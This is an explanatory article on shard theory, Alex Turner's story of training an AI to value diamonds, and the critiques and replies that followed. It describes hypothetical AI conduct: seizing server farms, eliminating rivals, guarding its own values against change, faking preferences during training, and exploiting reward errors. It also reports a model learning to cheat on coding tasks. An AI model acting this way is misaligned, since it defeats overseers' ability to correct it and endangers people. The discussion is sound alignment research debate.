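# Criticisms of shard theory and the replies of Alex Turner and Quintin Pope

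## What shard theory says and how Turner proposed to train an AI to value diamonds

Shard theory is an account of how people, and perhaps some AI systems, come to have values. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set it out in 2022 in a series of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss whether advanced AI will do what its makers intend. The theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens or weakens a system's computations according to a number called the reward. Turner and Pope argued that this training produces many small influences on decisions, which they called shards, each active only in some situations. Many writers on AI safety expected it to produce a system with a single goal, often to get as much reward as possible. The first long criticisms of shard theory appeared on the same websites in October 2022.

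Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. They wrote the series, *Shard Theory* (2022), with Charles Foster and Logan Smith. Turner later worked at Google DeepMind and resigned over its contract with the Pentagon, as he recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. His research group, Team Shard, is part of MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. He runs the group with Alex Cloud of Anthropic, according to MATS's *Team Shard* page. Nate Soares, who wrote one of the October 2022 criticisms, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He told the Carnegie Endowment that MIRI is older than the companies now racing to build superhuman AI.

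### How a shard forms

A shard is a learned computation that past reward has strengthened and that influences decisions in certain contexts. Critics later called this definition too loose to test. Pope and Turner illustrated the idea with the example of a baby drinking juice.

In their account, the genome gives a newborn a few simple reward circuits, such as one that fires at the taste of sugar, and leaves most of the cortex close to random. The baby moves more or less aimlessly until some juice reaches its tongue. The sugar sets off the reward circuit, and the brain strengthens the computations that it treats as responsible, a step called credit assignment. David Udell, in *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), written as part of Team Shard's research, guessed at a crude rule for this step, which is to strengthen whatever was running in the last 30 seconds but not just before. Such a rule would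 strengthen the computation that moved the baby's hand while juice was in view. At this point the baby has only a reflex to grab juice that is in front of it.

Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear next. This builds a world model, the part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what will follow from its actions. In time, the world model includes a concept of juice that can be active even when the juice is out of sight. This concept is active when rewards arrive, so credit assignment links grabbing to that concept. The baby can then turn around to get juice it knows is behind it.

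The last stage is planning. Once the child can imagine a course of action and predict the result, the juice shard adds weight to plans that lead to juice. Pope and Turner call this "bidding" for a plan. A juice shard might bid for walking to the kitchen, while a shard that formed around a parent's approval bids for staying at the table. Bidding is a metaphor for influencing the choice, and a simple shard need not have plans or awareness of its own. Udell thought, however, that large shards could become sophisticated enough for researchers to model them as parties to a negotiation.

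Shard theory says the same process explains adult values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives an example in which a friend's smile triggers reward, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard" that is active when the friend is nearby. Looking back on his research, Turner predicted from this that people should care more about those they can see, because their caring mostly formed in the presence of the people they cared about. This pattern fits shard theory, but it would also fit almost any theory in which habits depend on cues.

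Pope and Turner made claims about brains and claims about AI, and the two need separate evidence. Their theory of human values depends on the genome specifying fairly little, so that reward and experience shape most of what people value. Their claims about AI concern artificial neural networks, which have no genome. Turner later summarized those claims by saying that a trained network's behavior depends on the concepts it has learned, that different influences on its decisions become tied to different concepts, and that its overall behavior is the combined effect of those influences. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described the link between the human theory and the AI claims as a focus on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The link is an analogy, and Turner accepted that an AI will not have the brain's inductive biases, which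 are built-in tendencies to learn some things more readily than others. Evidence that genes shape human values in detail would therefore damage the human theory directly, but it would damage the AI claims only to the extent that they rely on that theory.

### Reward as a shaper of values

Turner made the argument about AI most fully in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argued that reinforcement learning does not normally produce a "reward optimizer", which he defined as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

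Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The training algorithm strengthens the computations running at that moment, which are mostly about trash, cans and arm movements. Later the robot learns that the button delivers reward. Turner asks why it would now seize the button, when training has never strengthened any computation aimed at pressing it. A robot with a strong trash shard might even avoid the button, since it could predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor. Turner describes the general point by saying that reward "chisels" cognition into an agent.

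One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so should favor agents that seek it. Turner replied that in training, reward always coincides with other things. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. He added that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without making them pursue it. Selection for high reward therefore doesn't by itself imply that agents will seek reward, but how often they come to seek it for other reasons remains open. Turner expected smart agents to care about reward, but less than about their primary values.

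He also narrowed the claim. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of a network's actions directly and do not plan with a separate model of the environment. The trash argument depends on an agent forming other values before it has any thoughts about reward. In 2025 he wrote that his original answer had missed that a language model has already learned about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins. The training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner said that this "may well" happen, and that it was a question for experiments.

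### The diamond training story

If reward shapes values, a designer might choose rewards to grow a particular value. Turner sketched how in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, posted in October 2022, which tells a story about an AI that ends up caring about diamonds. He picked diamonds because they are much simpler than human values, but he could still use them to test whether designers can decide what an AI will care about. The AI in the story kills everyone, but that doesn't matter for this purpose as long as it makes a great many diamonds.

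The goal in Turner's story is to train an AI that values diamonds, not one that maximizes their number. He added a note in December 2022 to stress this, saying that it seems "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that settles on optimizing a single quantity like diamonds. When Soares compared the story with MIRI's older diamond maximization problem, Turner replied in the comments on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that he had not claimed to solve that problem. He defended the story's template, but warned that he had invented many of the details and that many would prove wrong.

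In Turner's proposal, designers first pretrain a large network to predict several kinds of data, which gives it a world model. They then train it to imitate people, first in simulation and then as a real robot. Both sets of data contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the people in the data walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expected the network to acquire a concept of diamond much like the human one, based on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners studying the same world tend to arrive at many of the same concepts.

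**Reward for approaching diamonds.** Next the designers reward the robot for going near a diamond. Since the network already has the concept, a small change is enough to produce the rule "if diamond seen, move towards it". But it could also produce "go to gems" or "go to shiny objects", which would earn the same reward. So the designers swap the diamond for other things and penalize the robot for approaching them. Turner's examples include a sapphire, five chairs, and two non-diamond objects, one white and shiny and the other small. A robot that heads for gems loses reward at the sapphire, and one that heads for any object loses it at the chairs. Turner also suggested looking inside the network and choosing scenes in which only its diamond feature separates the right approaches from the wrong ones.

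The timing matters because the robot knows nothing about its training at this stage, so it cannot pretend to prefer diamonds to protect some other value. The designers also don't need an exact definition of a diamond, with a required purity or arrangement of atoms. Turner expected the shard to steer the robot towards typical diamonds, because the shard is based on a concept of typical diamonds. He thought a few mistaken rewards would do little harm, as they would only create weak shards for other things.

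The designers also offer the robot gambles. They penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five instead. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so this training favors computations that choose the higher expected number of diamonds. Turner noted that the training might also make the robot care somewhat more about reward.

The robot moves on to harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, and every success ends with a diamond. Every task therefore strengthens the diamond shard, while any maze shard that forms gains strength only in mazes. Turner argued that this also protects the concept of diamond as the world model grows more advanced. Using the existing concept already leads to reward, so training keeps reinforcing that use and is unlikely to replace the concept with a stranger one. The robot also acquires a substantial shard for seeking power,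 since power helps with many tasks, and weaker shards for reward and human approval.

**Reflection.** The robot keeps learning to predict its observations, which now depend on its own behavior, so to predict them well it has to predict itself. Turner compares this with a person who wants pretzels only when they are nearby. If he plans to walk past a bag of pretzels and forgets that being near it will make him want some, he will wrongly predict that he leaves the house without eating. The robot similarly learns which shards drive which decisions and how further training will change them. This is the start of reflection, in which an agent reasons about its own values, including whether to change them.

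**Resistance to value drift.** Value drift is change in an agent's values during training or self-modification. A reflective robot can predict that a plan would make it care less about diamonds and that fewer diamonds would result, so its diamond shard bids against the plan. Udell compared this to a student who turns down the best law school on offer because she fears it would make her more selfish. Turner's robot can also save copies of itself, test changes on one of them, and set a tripwire that restores an earlier version if its values shift. It needs these safeguards because continued training also strengthens its power-seeking shard, which could come to dominate. While it works on this problem, the robot takes over server farms and eliminates its rivals.

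An agent that mainly values diamonds has a reason to go on valuing them, but an agent with any other dominant value would have the same reason to keep it. This step therefore depends on the diamond shard being the strongest when the robot becomes able to protect its values.

### A hundred lost diamonds and the values handshake

Even then, the robot's values can conflict. It has one subshard for acquiring diamonds, active in most situations, and another for looking at diamonds, active when one is close by. Suppose one diamond is nearby and the robot has a brief chance to acquire 100 more farther away. The nearby diamond strongly activates the looking subshard, so the robot goes to look at it and misses the chance to acquire the others.

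If the robot had secured the 100 diamonds first, it could have looked at the nearby one afterwards. The acquiring subshard would have been 100 diamonds better off, and the looking subshard would have lost only a little time. Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms no one a Pareto improvement, and Turner applies the term to shards. Both subshards do better if the robot rewrites itself to follow one consistent policy in every situation, so both have reason to support the rewrite.

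Turner calls the resulting settlement a values handshake. The shards end up with one stable set of goals, which covers diamonds acquired, time spent near diamonds, time spent looking at them, power, and victories in games. The AI makes an enormous number of diamonds because the more aggressive diamond subshards were the strongest before the settlement. So shard theory is compatible with an agent that eventually acts on a single utility function, a consistent ranking of outcomes. Turner claims that such a function would be a compromise among values the agent had already acquired in training.

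The example is an easy case because the AI can leave the nearby diamond for later. If looking and acquiring competed, a Pareto improvement would not determine how much of one to give up for the other. Turner says the strongest and most reflective subshards shape the outcome, but he gives no rule for the bargain between them.

### Turner's open questions

Turner ended the story with five questions that he had not answered:

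1. Is the shard theory picture broadly right?
2. How can designers ensure that the AI forms the concept of a diamond?
3. How can they ensure that it forms a diamond shard?
4. How can they ensure that the diamond shard generalizes, and connects with the agent's model of itself well enough that other shards do not remove it?
5. How can they avoid a catastrophic change in the agent's concepts when it suddenly becomes more reflective?

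Turner illustrates the fifth with an AI that has always believed it is a robot and then discovers that it is running on a server farm. It is unclear what "being near a diamond" would then mean to the AI, or whether its shard for being near diamonds would still activate.

He thought the second and third questions were the most tractable because they concern early training and researchers can study them by looking inside current networks. He wrote that the fourth probably needs a better theory of how values form. For the first, he offered the example of humans and some "weak-moderate" evidence from videos of trained AI agents, and left the rest to experiment. He considered all five questions more basic than the problems other approaches face, such as finding a grading rule that a superintelligent AI cannot exploit. He expected a similar story about human values to be harder to tell, but not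 fundamentally harder.

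## Soares's argument about diamonds and the answers to it

Soares posted his criticism on October 13, 2022. He welcomed the diamond training story for being concrete and said he was only sketching his own beliefs in reply. He thought his objections to the story applied to shard theory in general. He had already argued that it is unnatural for an AI to end up nice, and he thought the same of the other values that shard theorists hoped to grow. Turner replied in the comments that he preferred the word "contingent" to "unnatural", because in his theory niceness is a predictable result of how people learn.

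### Whether the training produces intelligence

Soares first objected that the training would produce a robot that heads for diamonds and can't do much else. Walking up to a diamond takes little thought, so a robot trained only to do this would never learn to think. The designers could add tasks that require thinking, but then the rewards would strengthen whatever helps the robot think. Soares expected the robot to end up with goals such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently, which have nothing in particular to do with diamonds.

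Turner pointed out that his curriculum already included demanding tasks, such as chess. He also argued that the AI might surpass the people it learned from. Simple statistical formulas often predict outcomes better than experts do. A common explanation is that experts are good at noticing which factors matter, such as a patient's weight, but bad at deciding how much each should count. An AI that has learned many skills by imitation might similarly improve a great deal even if reinforcement learning changed only which skills it used and when. Turner conceded that this would take a lot of training data.

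In his reply, Turner addressed the doubt about intelligence but agreed that the AI would acquire other goals even if the story went well. He later added that he saw no problem with an AI that also valued understanding the world. But this is harmless only if the AI still cares about diamonds after it has reconsidered its values, which Soares also doubted.

### Proxies for diamonds

Soares also expected the AI to learn proxies, things that go along with diamonds in training and earn the same reward. It might value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds rather than the existence of diamonds.

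Turner asked why Soares had written "rather than" instead of "in addition to". Turner's story allows for shards that value other things, as long as the diamond shard is strong. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, and said this was one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong. But he thought fairly simple measures could probably prevent it. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* suggests swapping the diamond for other objects, and includes Charles Foster's suggestion to put a label reading "diamond" under the diamond. The label should activate the network's concept of diamond more strongly and make training more likely to build on that concept.

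Turner called the problem a research question, not a fatal flaw, and he had some reason to think that researchers could study it in today's networks. His story cites the paper *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that different neural networks learn the examples in a dataset in a similar order. Stronger networks first learn the examples that weaker ones learn, then learn others. If shards form in a similarly regular order, researchers could use small networks to predict which shards will form early in the training of large networks. However, the paper tested networks that classify images and text, not agents that learn from reward, and the pattern disappeared on some artificial datasets built for the paper.

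Swapping objects teaches the robot to tell a diamond from a sapphire, but the robot is still near a diamond whenever it gets a reward. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in the comments on Turner's story. He noted that arguably none of the training rewards the robot for bringing more diamonds into existence. The robot might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away, which would give it a reason not to make many. Wentworth suggested rewarding it for the total amount of diamond in its environment instead.

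Turner agreed that the designers could add diamond-making to the curriculum. But he expected a shard for acquiring diamonds to lead to making them anyway. As a comparison, he said he liked the idea of Dyson swarms, huge fleets of solar collectors around a star, though he had never been rewarded for building one. Wentworth's fix is simple, which supports Turner's view that proxies are a manageable problem. However, the designers would have to notice each gap in the curriculum before the AI's values became hard to change.

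### What reflection does to the AI's values

Soares thought the plan would fail badly once the AI was smart enough to reflect. By then it would have many conflicting values, and what it ended up wanting would depend on how it resolved the conflicts. He gave the example of people who could not bear to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but could drop a nuclear bomb. They care most about people who are in front of them. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by caring more about distant people or less about those nearby.

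Soares's other example was a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger, but the person might side with the unease after thinking it over. Reflection could lead an AI to reject a strong diamond shard in the same way. Soares found nothing about this in the part of Turner's story on reflection, except that the AI would be able to tell it had shards.

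Turner replied that his argument was in the next two parts, on value drift and the values handshake, where the diamond shard bids against plans that would make the AI care less about diamonds.

Turner also responded to the example of the person who enjoys mockery. He said that to survive, a shard must be active in many situations, including during reflection, and not just strong in one kind of situation. The taste for mockery can lose because it directly opposes other powerful values, such as kindness. Turner expected a diamond shard to face milder conflict. A shard for making staples, for example, would compete with it for energy and materials, but the AI could use one kind of comet for staples and another for diamonds. He still called Soares's concern "a live and legit worry" and wanted more serious work on it, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

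Turner's argument depends, as he acknowledged, on the AI having a strong diamond shard when its values settle. Soares doubted that the AI would have a diamond shard at all, and thought that even an AI with one would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond. Turner asked why the diamond shard wouldn't bid against that plan. It would do so successfully if it was based on an accurate concept of diamonds and had enough influence. But a shard for glittering stones would defend itself just as well, so the argument doesn't show that diamond values would be in charge when reflection began. Turner relied on the earlier training to establish that.

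The shard must also take part in the reflection. A commenter on Soares's post argued that the AI's final values would come mostly from the one or few shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, rather than from an average of all its shards weighted by strength. The commenter contrasted an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which people who reflect on it tend to treat as a quirk to plan around, with a belief that eating ice cream is morally valuable. The commenter thought shards for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because they would be tied to the planning that first carries out reflection.

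This is a real difficulty for Turner, whose robot acquires a substantial power-seeking shard from the same tasks that strengthen its diamond shard. In his story the robot usually knows from the start of a maze that there is a diamond at the end, so the diamond shard should also influence the planning, though it is unclear how much. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a similar risk that, in an AI with motives modeled on human ones, desires about future outcomes will eventually squash motives like honesty and helpfulness.

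Another commenter suggested training the AI's reflection too, by having the AI think about its own values and rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. But an AI that can examine its own values may also know which conclusion earns the reward, so unlike the robot in Turner's early training, it could fake its preferences. The designers would have to start this training before the AI understood its situation well.

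The commenter lc thought that human evolution counted against Soares's pessimism. Evolution gave people separate drives, such as wanting sex and wanting to keep their children safe, instead of a single drive to spread their genes, yet many people still have children despite education and contraception. Another commenter answered that people tend to have fewer children as they become richer and better educated, and that many of them put other things first. Lc replied that some people in every country still choose to have large families, and concluded that the problems Soares described were real but did not guarantee complete failure. The example shows that a value can survive a large increase in power and knowledge, but it survives only in some people, whereas Turner's story depends on what happens in a single AI.

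### The diamond maximization problem

Soares's last objection was that Turner had worked on an easier problem than the one MIRI had posed. The diamond maximization problem is to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing. A solution may use an unrealistically simple model of the world and assume unlimited computing power. Diamonds are only an example; the purpose is to learn how to make an intelligent system pursue a chosen goal. An AI that probably makes a decent number of diamonds, but spends much of its resources on other things, would not solve the problem. Soares described Turner's plan as training an AI around diamonds and hoping that some concern for them survives. He thought that even if this worked a little, it would not teach anyone how to give an AI a chosen goal reliably.

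Turner denied that he had tried to solve that problem, and he also argued that MIRI should not have chosen it. In his view, the equivalent goal for human values would be an AI that, among other things, really helps people, not one that perfectly maximizes human values. He also thought that assuming unlimited computing power misled researchers by encouraging them to imagine an AI that rates every possible plan and picks the highest-rated one. Such an AI would find any plan that its rating method had overrated, and Turner thought the design was basically impossible to align.

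Turner compared his proposal to advising someone to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain how the finished network will recognize objects. Similarly, he argued, if nobody knows how to make an AI care about anything in the real world, a plausible way to train one to make diamonds is progress.

The comparison is a fair defense of learning by experiment, but engineers can retrain a vision system if it fails on new images. In Turner's story, the AI takes over the world before its values have fully settled, and by then no one can retrain it. Soares wanted a method that would be reliable before that point, and Turner offered one he thought was likely to work.

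### Errors in the rewards

Wentworth thought most pieces of Turner's story were right, but he saw a fatal flaw in how it treated mistakes. The story originally assumed that the presence of a diamond would perfectly separate the cases in which the robot was rewarded from those in which it was penalized. But people make mistakes when they give rewards. Unlike the concept of diamond, a concept of how people actually give rewards would predict those mistakes. Wentworth argued that once the AI had such a concept, training would strengthen a shard based on it more than the diamond shard.

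Turner removed the word "perfectly" from the story and said that the story did not depend on it. He was imagining between 50 and 1,000 trials at the start of reinforcement learning. By then the network would already have a concept of diamonds, but no information about how its trainers gave rewards. He saw no reason for it to learn this when it could use the concept it had.

Pope added that it is very hard for learning systems to infer the hidden causes of what they observe. People have to read neuroscience to learn about their own reward circuits, and even neuroscientists don't usually spend their lives trying to activate those circuits. He said that neural networks readily memorize exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding a more complicated rule that explains them.

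Wentworth partly accepted this and revised his argument to say that the AI could exploit any simple pattern in the mistakes without understanding the whole process behind the rewards. His example was an AI trained on human feedback that learned to hold a grabber in front of a ball, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. He also pointed out that the concept of a diamond is not a goal until the network combines it with other concepts, as in "approach the diamond" or "make diamonds", and the result may be no simpler than a goal that exploits a common mistake. This version of the objection is harder to answer, because a network has less need to memorize mistakes one by one if they follow a simple pattern.

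Pope agreed that something like this would happen, but he expected the AI to have both kinds of shard. He expected a large collection of shards, each with a slightly different interpretation of "diamond". Such an AI might prefer cut and polished diamonds to a giant slab of pure diamond, because the people who trained it thought of diamonds as jewels.

Wentworth asked why having many shards would help. If all of them are imperfect proxies, some bad plan probably scores well with every one of them, because the conditions that make one proxy fail often make others fail too. Shards that share a mistake could also outvote the rest. He expected this to happen easily, because he thought training increases a shard's weight exponentially with the amount of information it predicts correctly.

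Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 rewards are mistaken, and that a shard's weight relative to the diamond shard doubles each time it predicts one of the mistakes. Its relative weight would end up 1,024 times as large. Turner expected the harm to be roughly proportional to the share of mistakes, in which case an error rate of 1% would do little damage. He accepted that exponential growth would leave fewer shards in control and give his story much less room for error. Wentworth later said that his objection didn't depend on exponential growth, because long training on varied data or a winner-take-all contest between shards could have a similar effect.

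Turner also answered the worry about plans that fool every shard. He imagined an AI whose concept of diamonds has a flaw that makes it respond very strongly to diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. If the AI fully considered a plan to grow these bacteria, it would rate the plan far too highly. But it can predict in advance that the plan won't lead to diamonds, so it has no reason to pursue it. In the same way, someone who values time with friends doesn't look for ways to trick himself into thinking he is with them. Turner also thought that having more shards made it more likely that at least some would match what the designers wanted.

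This works when the AI can recognize the flaw as a mistake about diamonds, but not when the mistake has become part of what the AI wants. An AI that has learned to value polished jewels is not being fooled when it chooses them, and reflection would give it a reason to keep choosing them. Turner later granted that designers might have to be very careful with the rewards they give in training, but he still thought his approach avoided the much harder task of finding a grading rule that no AI could exploit.

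### Byrnes on when an AI's desires should stop changing

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn much as the brain does, connected these problems in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He describes an AI whose desires change with each reward to fit the reward function more closely. If this goes on for too long, the AI learns to exploit errors in the reward function, much as Wentworth feared. If it stops too early, the AI is stuck with the desires it has by then. Byrnes cites Turner's story as an example of an AI that stops the process itself, to protect desires that its designers are happy with. He compares this to his own decision never to smoke, because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes.

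Byrnes largely agrees with Turner that an AI would protect its desires if they concern the distant future. A man who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament, for example, would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But Byrnes calls this tendency to protect desires a very strong default rather than a certainty, since people are often glad that their values have changed with age. He also notes that an AI could protect bad desires from correction in the same way.

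A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that desires triggered only by a particular situation don't protect themselves like this. For example, someone whose quickest route to work goes through a passage that smells terrible may dislike the smell but not mind wearing a mask, even though the mask stops the dislike from ever being triggered. This matters for shard theory because shards depend on context. Turner's main diamond shard might still protect itself, since by the time the robot reflects, the shard is active in most situations and favors plans expected to produce more diamonds. A shard for looking at nearby diamonds would have less protection.

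Stopping early also makes the result depend on which desires the AI happened to acquire first. Byrnes says that training details or even chance could determine this, though he considers it a minor problem. Turner's story relies on early values having a lasting effect, which one reader had questioned in 2022. The reader thought the effect might fade in very large networks, because each training step changes them less. To the reader, it also seemed too good to be true that the quirks of this kind of training would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that effective learning methods may well have convenient properties, especially if human learning has them.

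Byrnes is more worried about what happens to the AI's concepts. A concept like "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and new technology could create situations that fit some of them and not others. People can then consult their own moral feelings, but an AI without humanlike social instincts would have nothing equivalent. Turner raises the same problem in his open question about sudden changes in the AI's concepts. Diamonds are an easier case than flourishing, because chemistry settles most doubts about what counts as a diamond.

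Human values may also be harder to teach. Turner argued, in answer to the problem of errors in the rewards, that the AI would have the right concept before it could learn a wrong one. This is plausible for diamonds, which the AI would know about from pretraining. But Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before it learns "don't be misleading", because people visibly react when they catch it. In that case the unwanted value would form first, and an AI that protected its early values would keep it.

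## The charge that shard theory is too vague to test

Soares and Wentworth argued that Turner's training would not produce the values he expected. Other readers had trouble working out what shard theory predicted. They asked for definitions and testable claims, pointed to choices the training plan left open, and wanted to know how simple shards turn into an agent that plans.

### Definitions and predictions

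In November 2022, the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis wrote that he had read several shard theory posts and still couldn't see the big picture. He was used to "theory" meaning a general, falsifiable claim about data. He concluded that Turner and Pope were mostly developing a language in which someone could later state such a theory. He compared this to the arrow diagrams that researchers use to study causes, which predict nothing by themselves but let people state causal theories clearly. Anthis also thought that the main post on human values would lose very little if "value" replaced "shard".

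Turner replied that calling the current version a theory "may have been a mistake", partly for the reasons Anthis gave. He accepted that it didn't yet make precise predictions but thought it made some informal ones. His example was an agent trained on mazes, which always starts on the left and has to reach a red exit somewhere in the right half. Turner expected the agent to learn something more like two separate influences, one for going right and one for going to red things, than a single goal of reaching the exit that it would search for in every maze. It would competently go right when no red was in sight and head for a red square when one was in view.

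An agent that wandered aimlessly whenever the red square was missing would count against this prediction. But Turner wrote only that the agent "may" learn these two influences, and he didn't say what it would do if the red square were on the left. To predict that, he would need to know how strong each shard was.

Turner had also defended the theory with the example of experiments in which people obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Showing people a dog does not make them obey in this way. He attributed the difference to past rewards for deferring to authority, which came in situations involving people like the man in the coat. Shard theory would have trouble explaining people who became unusually obedient around chihuahuas. So the theory does rule something out, although most theories in which people learn from experience would rule it out too.

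In December 2022, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Team Shard, condensed the theory into nine theses. He found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent. He also found no specific claims about how much weight each shard has or how their bids combine into an action. He recommended writing down a formal model, even a toy one, and looking for shards in small trained agents.

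Chan tried to distinguish shards from subagents, the smaller agents in some models of a divided mind. He wrote that subagents have goals and pursue them fairly rationally, while a shard may be little more than a reflex. A writer who had developed a subagent model answered that some of his subagents also ran on habit and that they, like shards, sent competing bids to a selection mechanism. Chan agreed that the two models had a lot in common. Without a definition of shards, it was hard to say what finding them in a network would show that finding subagents would not.

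In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang (2023) suggested treating shard theory as a "bag of related claims" and judging each one separately. He fully agreed with two of the ten claims he listed, that researchers should study how people get their values and that the whole training process determines how an agent behaves. Neither of these mentions shards, but four of the others do. Of those four, he tentatively accepted the definition of a shard and was undecided on the other three.

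Lang doubted that the definition predicts much about artificial agents. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Turner discussed, the algorithm already strengthens whatever came before a reward, so calling the results shards adds no prediction. The same idea is a real claim about people, because nobody knows for certain that human learning works this way. Lang also noticed that the definition covers only computations that helped the agent get reward. If an agent does something useless just before it earns a reward, training will probably strengthen the useless action too, but the computations behind it belong to no shard.

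Lang described a more specific version of shard theory that researchers could test. In this version, each active shard adds to the scores of the actions it favors, and the network converts the total scores into probabilities. For example, suppose Turner's maze agent can only go left or right, and there is a red square on its left. The shard for red things adds 2 to the score for left, and the shard for going right adds 1 to the score for right. The standard softmax formula then gives a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%, for going left. If the red square disappears, the scores become 0 and 1, and the agent goes right with a probability of about 73%. Researchers could look inside a network to see whether separate contributions add up like this. Lang didn't know if they do, and he thought looking would be more useful than further speculation.

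In a 2023 discussion of Turner's predictions about a maze-running network, Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, asked him for formal definitions, though not for hundreds of hours of proofs. She wrote that he used words like "motivations" without defining them, so she couldn't tell whether his claims conflicted with anyone else's. Nothing she had read ruled out that shards were subagents with their own utility functions. She also thought it was a bad sign that the clearest summary of the theory came from someone outside the team.

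Turner answered that his intuitions could be informal as long as other people could check the predictions he drew from them, such as his prediction of where a network trained to find cheese would go. He agreed that the wider theory needed more precision and said he had started the maze project for that reason. He said the project had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of a "shard-based agent".

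Turner's answer is right about single predictions, but it doesn't fully address Krakovna's complaint. If his intuitions are informal, a correct prediction may show only that he has good intuitions. It would support the theory only if someone else could derive the same prediction from the theory.

The same problem came up in 2025, when Turner claimed a success for the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Other researchers had rewarded a language model only for honest solutions to coding problems, and it still became more likely to cheat. Turner said that his view of reward had helped him predict this result and encourage the research, but he then explained that his prediction had been less precise. He had wondered whether a model could learn to cheat even from perfect feedback, and he had encouraged research into how a model's reasoning affects what it learns. One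 commenter credited him mainly with leading people to an interesting experiment, arguing that many others would have guessed the result if told the setup. Another, Oliver Daniels, thought that broad claims about the theory's novelty drew attention away from the better question of how much the order of events in training affects an agent's final values.

Turner's group still regards the mathematics as unfinished. MATS invites applicants to Team Shard to help "formalize shard theory itself" and says the time is ripe to do so. One proposal on LessWrong is to take the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's weights, use software to break them into a small number of recurring patterns, and call those patterns shards. That would provide the procedure Chan was looking for, but it was only a suggestion for someone to try.

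### Choices that the training plan leaves open

Charlie Steiner's *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) raised a more practical problem. Steiner considered a plan like the diamond training story, in which designers reward an AI for good behavior in the hope that it will come to value what people value. He argued that the designers would have to make many choices without knowing how to make them well. In his original title, he called these steps "magic", meaning things people need to remind themselves they don't know how to do.

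One such choice is how hard to make the training. In very simple environments, the AI could earn its rewards with rules that have nothing to do with people. If the tasks become hard too quickly, it may get stuck with rules that work better than nothing but aren't what the designers wanted. Steiner gave the example of someone who learns chess by playing a very strong program and gets a reward for every piece captured. This person will learn to trade pieces but not to win. The designers must also decide which people the AI should treat well, over what period, and how to reward its choices in ethical dilemmas.

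Researchers also have to get the timing of reflection right, because that is when the AI locks in its values. Locking them in too early or too late would cause much the same problems that Byrnes later described. Steiner thought researchers could start work on the curriculum now, by studying how different training tasks affect behavior in simulated games, but he didn't think they were ready to study reflection.

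Chan had questioned whether a well-chosen curriculum would be enough. He pointed to small networks that learn to add numbers as if on a clock face, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. These networks represent the numbers as waves. Chan compared four such networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Three relied on four wave frequencies and the other on three, while an earlier network had used five. This is indirect evidence because it concerns arithmetic rather than values, but it shows that controlling everything a network sees may not be enough to control how it works.

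Turner objected to the word "magic" because he thought it would make people believe his approach needed something impossible. He said he had already raised many of the same issues, including in the open questions at the end of the diamond story. He also thought it "quite plausible" that the approach needed little further work, because values might form easily and reliably under most reasonable choices. Steiner asked how anyone would learn that this was true.

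Turner answered that a method can work without anyone knowing that it will. If AIs readily pick up many values, and a lot of these involve caring about people, the obvious training setups may succeed. He agreed that people would need more information to be confident of this beforehand. He distinguished saying "I don't know how to solve alignment" from saying that he doesn't know whether he knows how.

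Steiner accepted the distinction but still expected the plan to fail if people just went ahead with it. He argued that a method is robust only to some range of choices, and that designers who misunderstand the problem may choose outside that range. The chance of success would fall exponentially with the number of choices. For example, if designers had an 80% chance of getting each of ten independent choices right, they would get all ten right only about 11% of the time.

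A supporter of shard theory replied that the designers wouldn't need to be so exact, because almost any set of values friendly to people would be good enough to prevent a catastrophe, and designers could correct the rest as they went along. The supporter also doubted that an AI's values would lock in, since people who reflect on their values still change them. Steiner answered that the human case doesn't show that AIs will behave the same way. By lock-in he meant something like avoiding heroin because one knows what it does to the brain's reward system, and he asked when an AI would begin to protect itself like this.

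Turner's distinction is sound, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to start the training. In the diamond story the AI takes over the world, so its designers would have to know beforehand that their choices were good enough. Turner conceded that they don't know this yet, and Steiner's question about how they could find out is still open.

### From simple shards to planning agents

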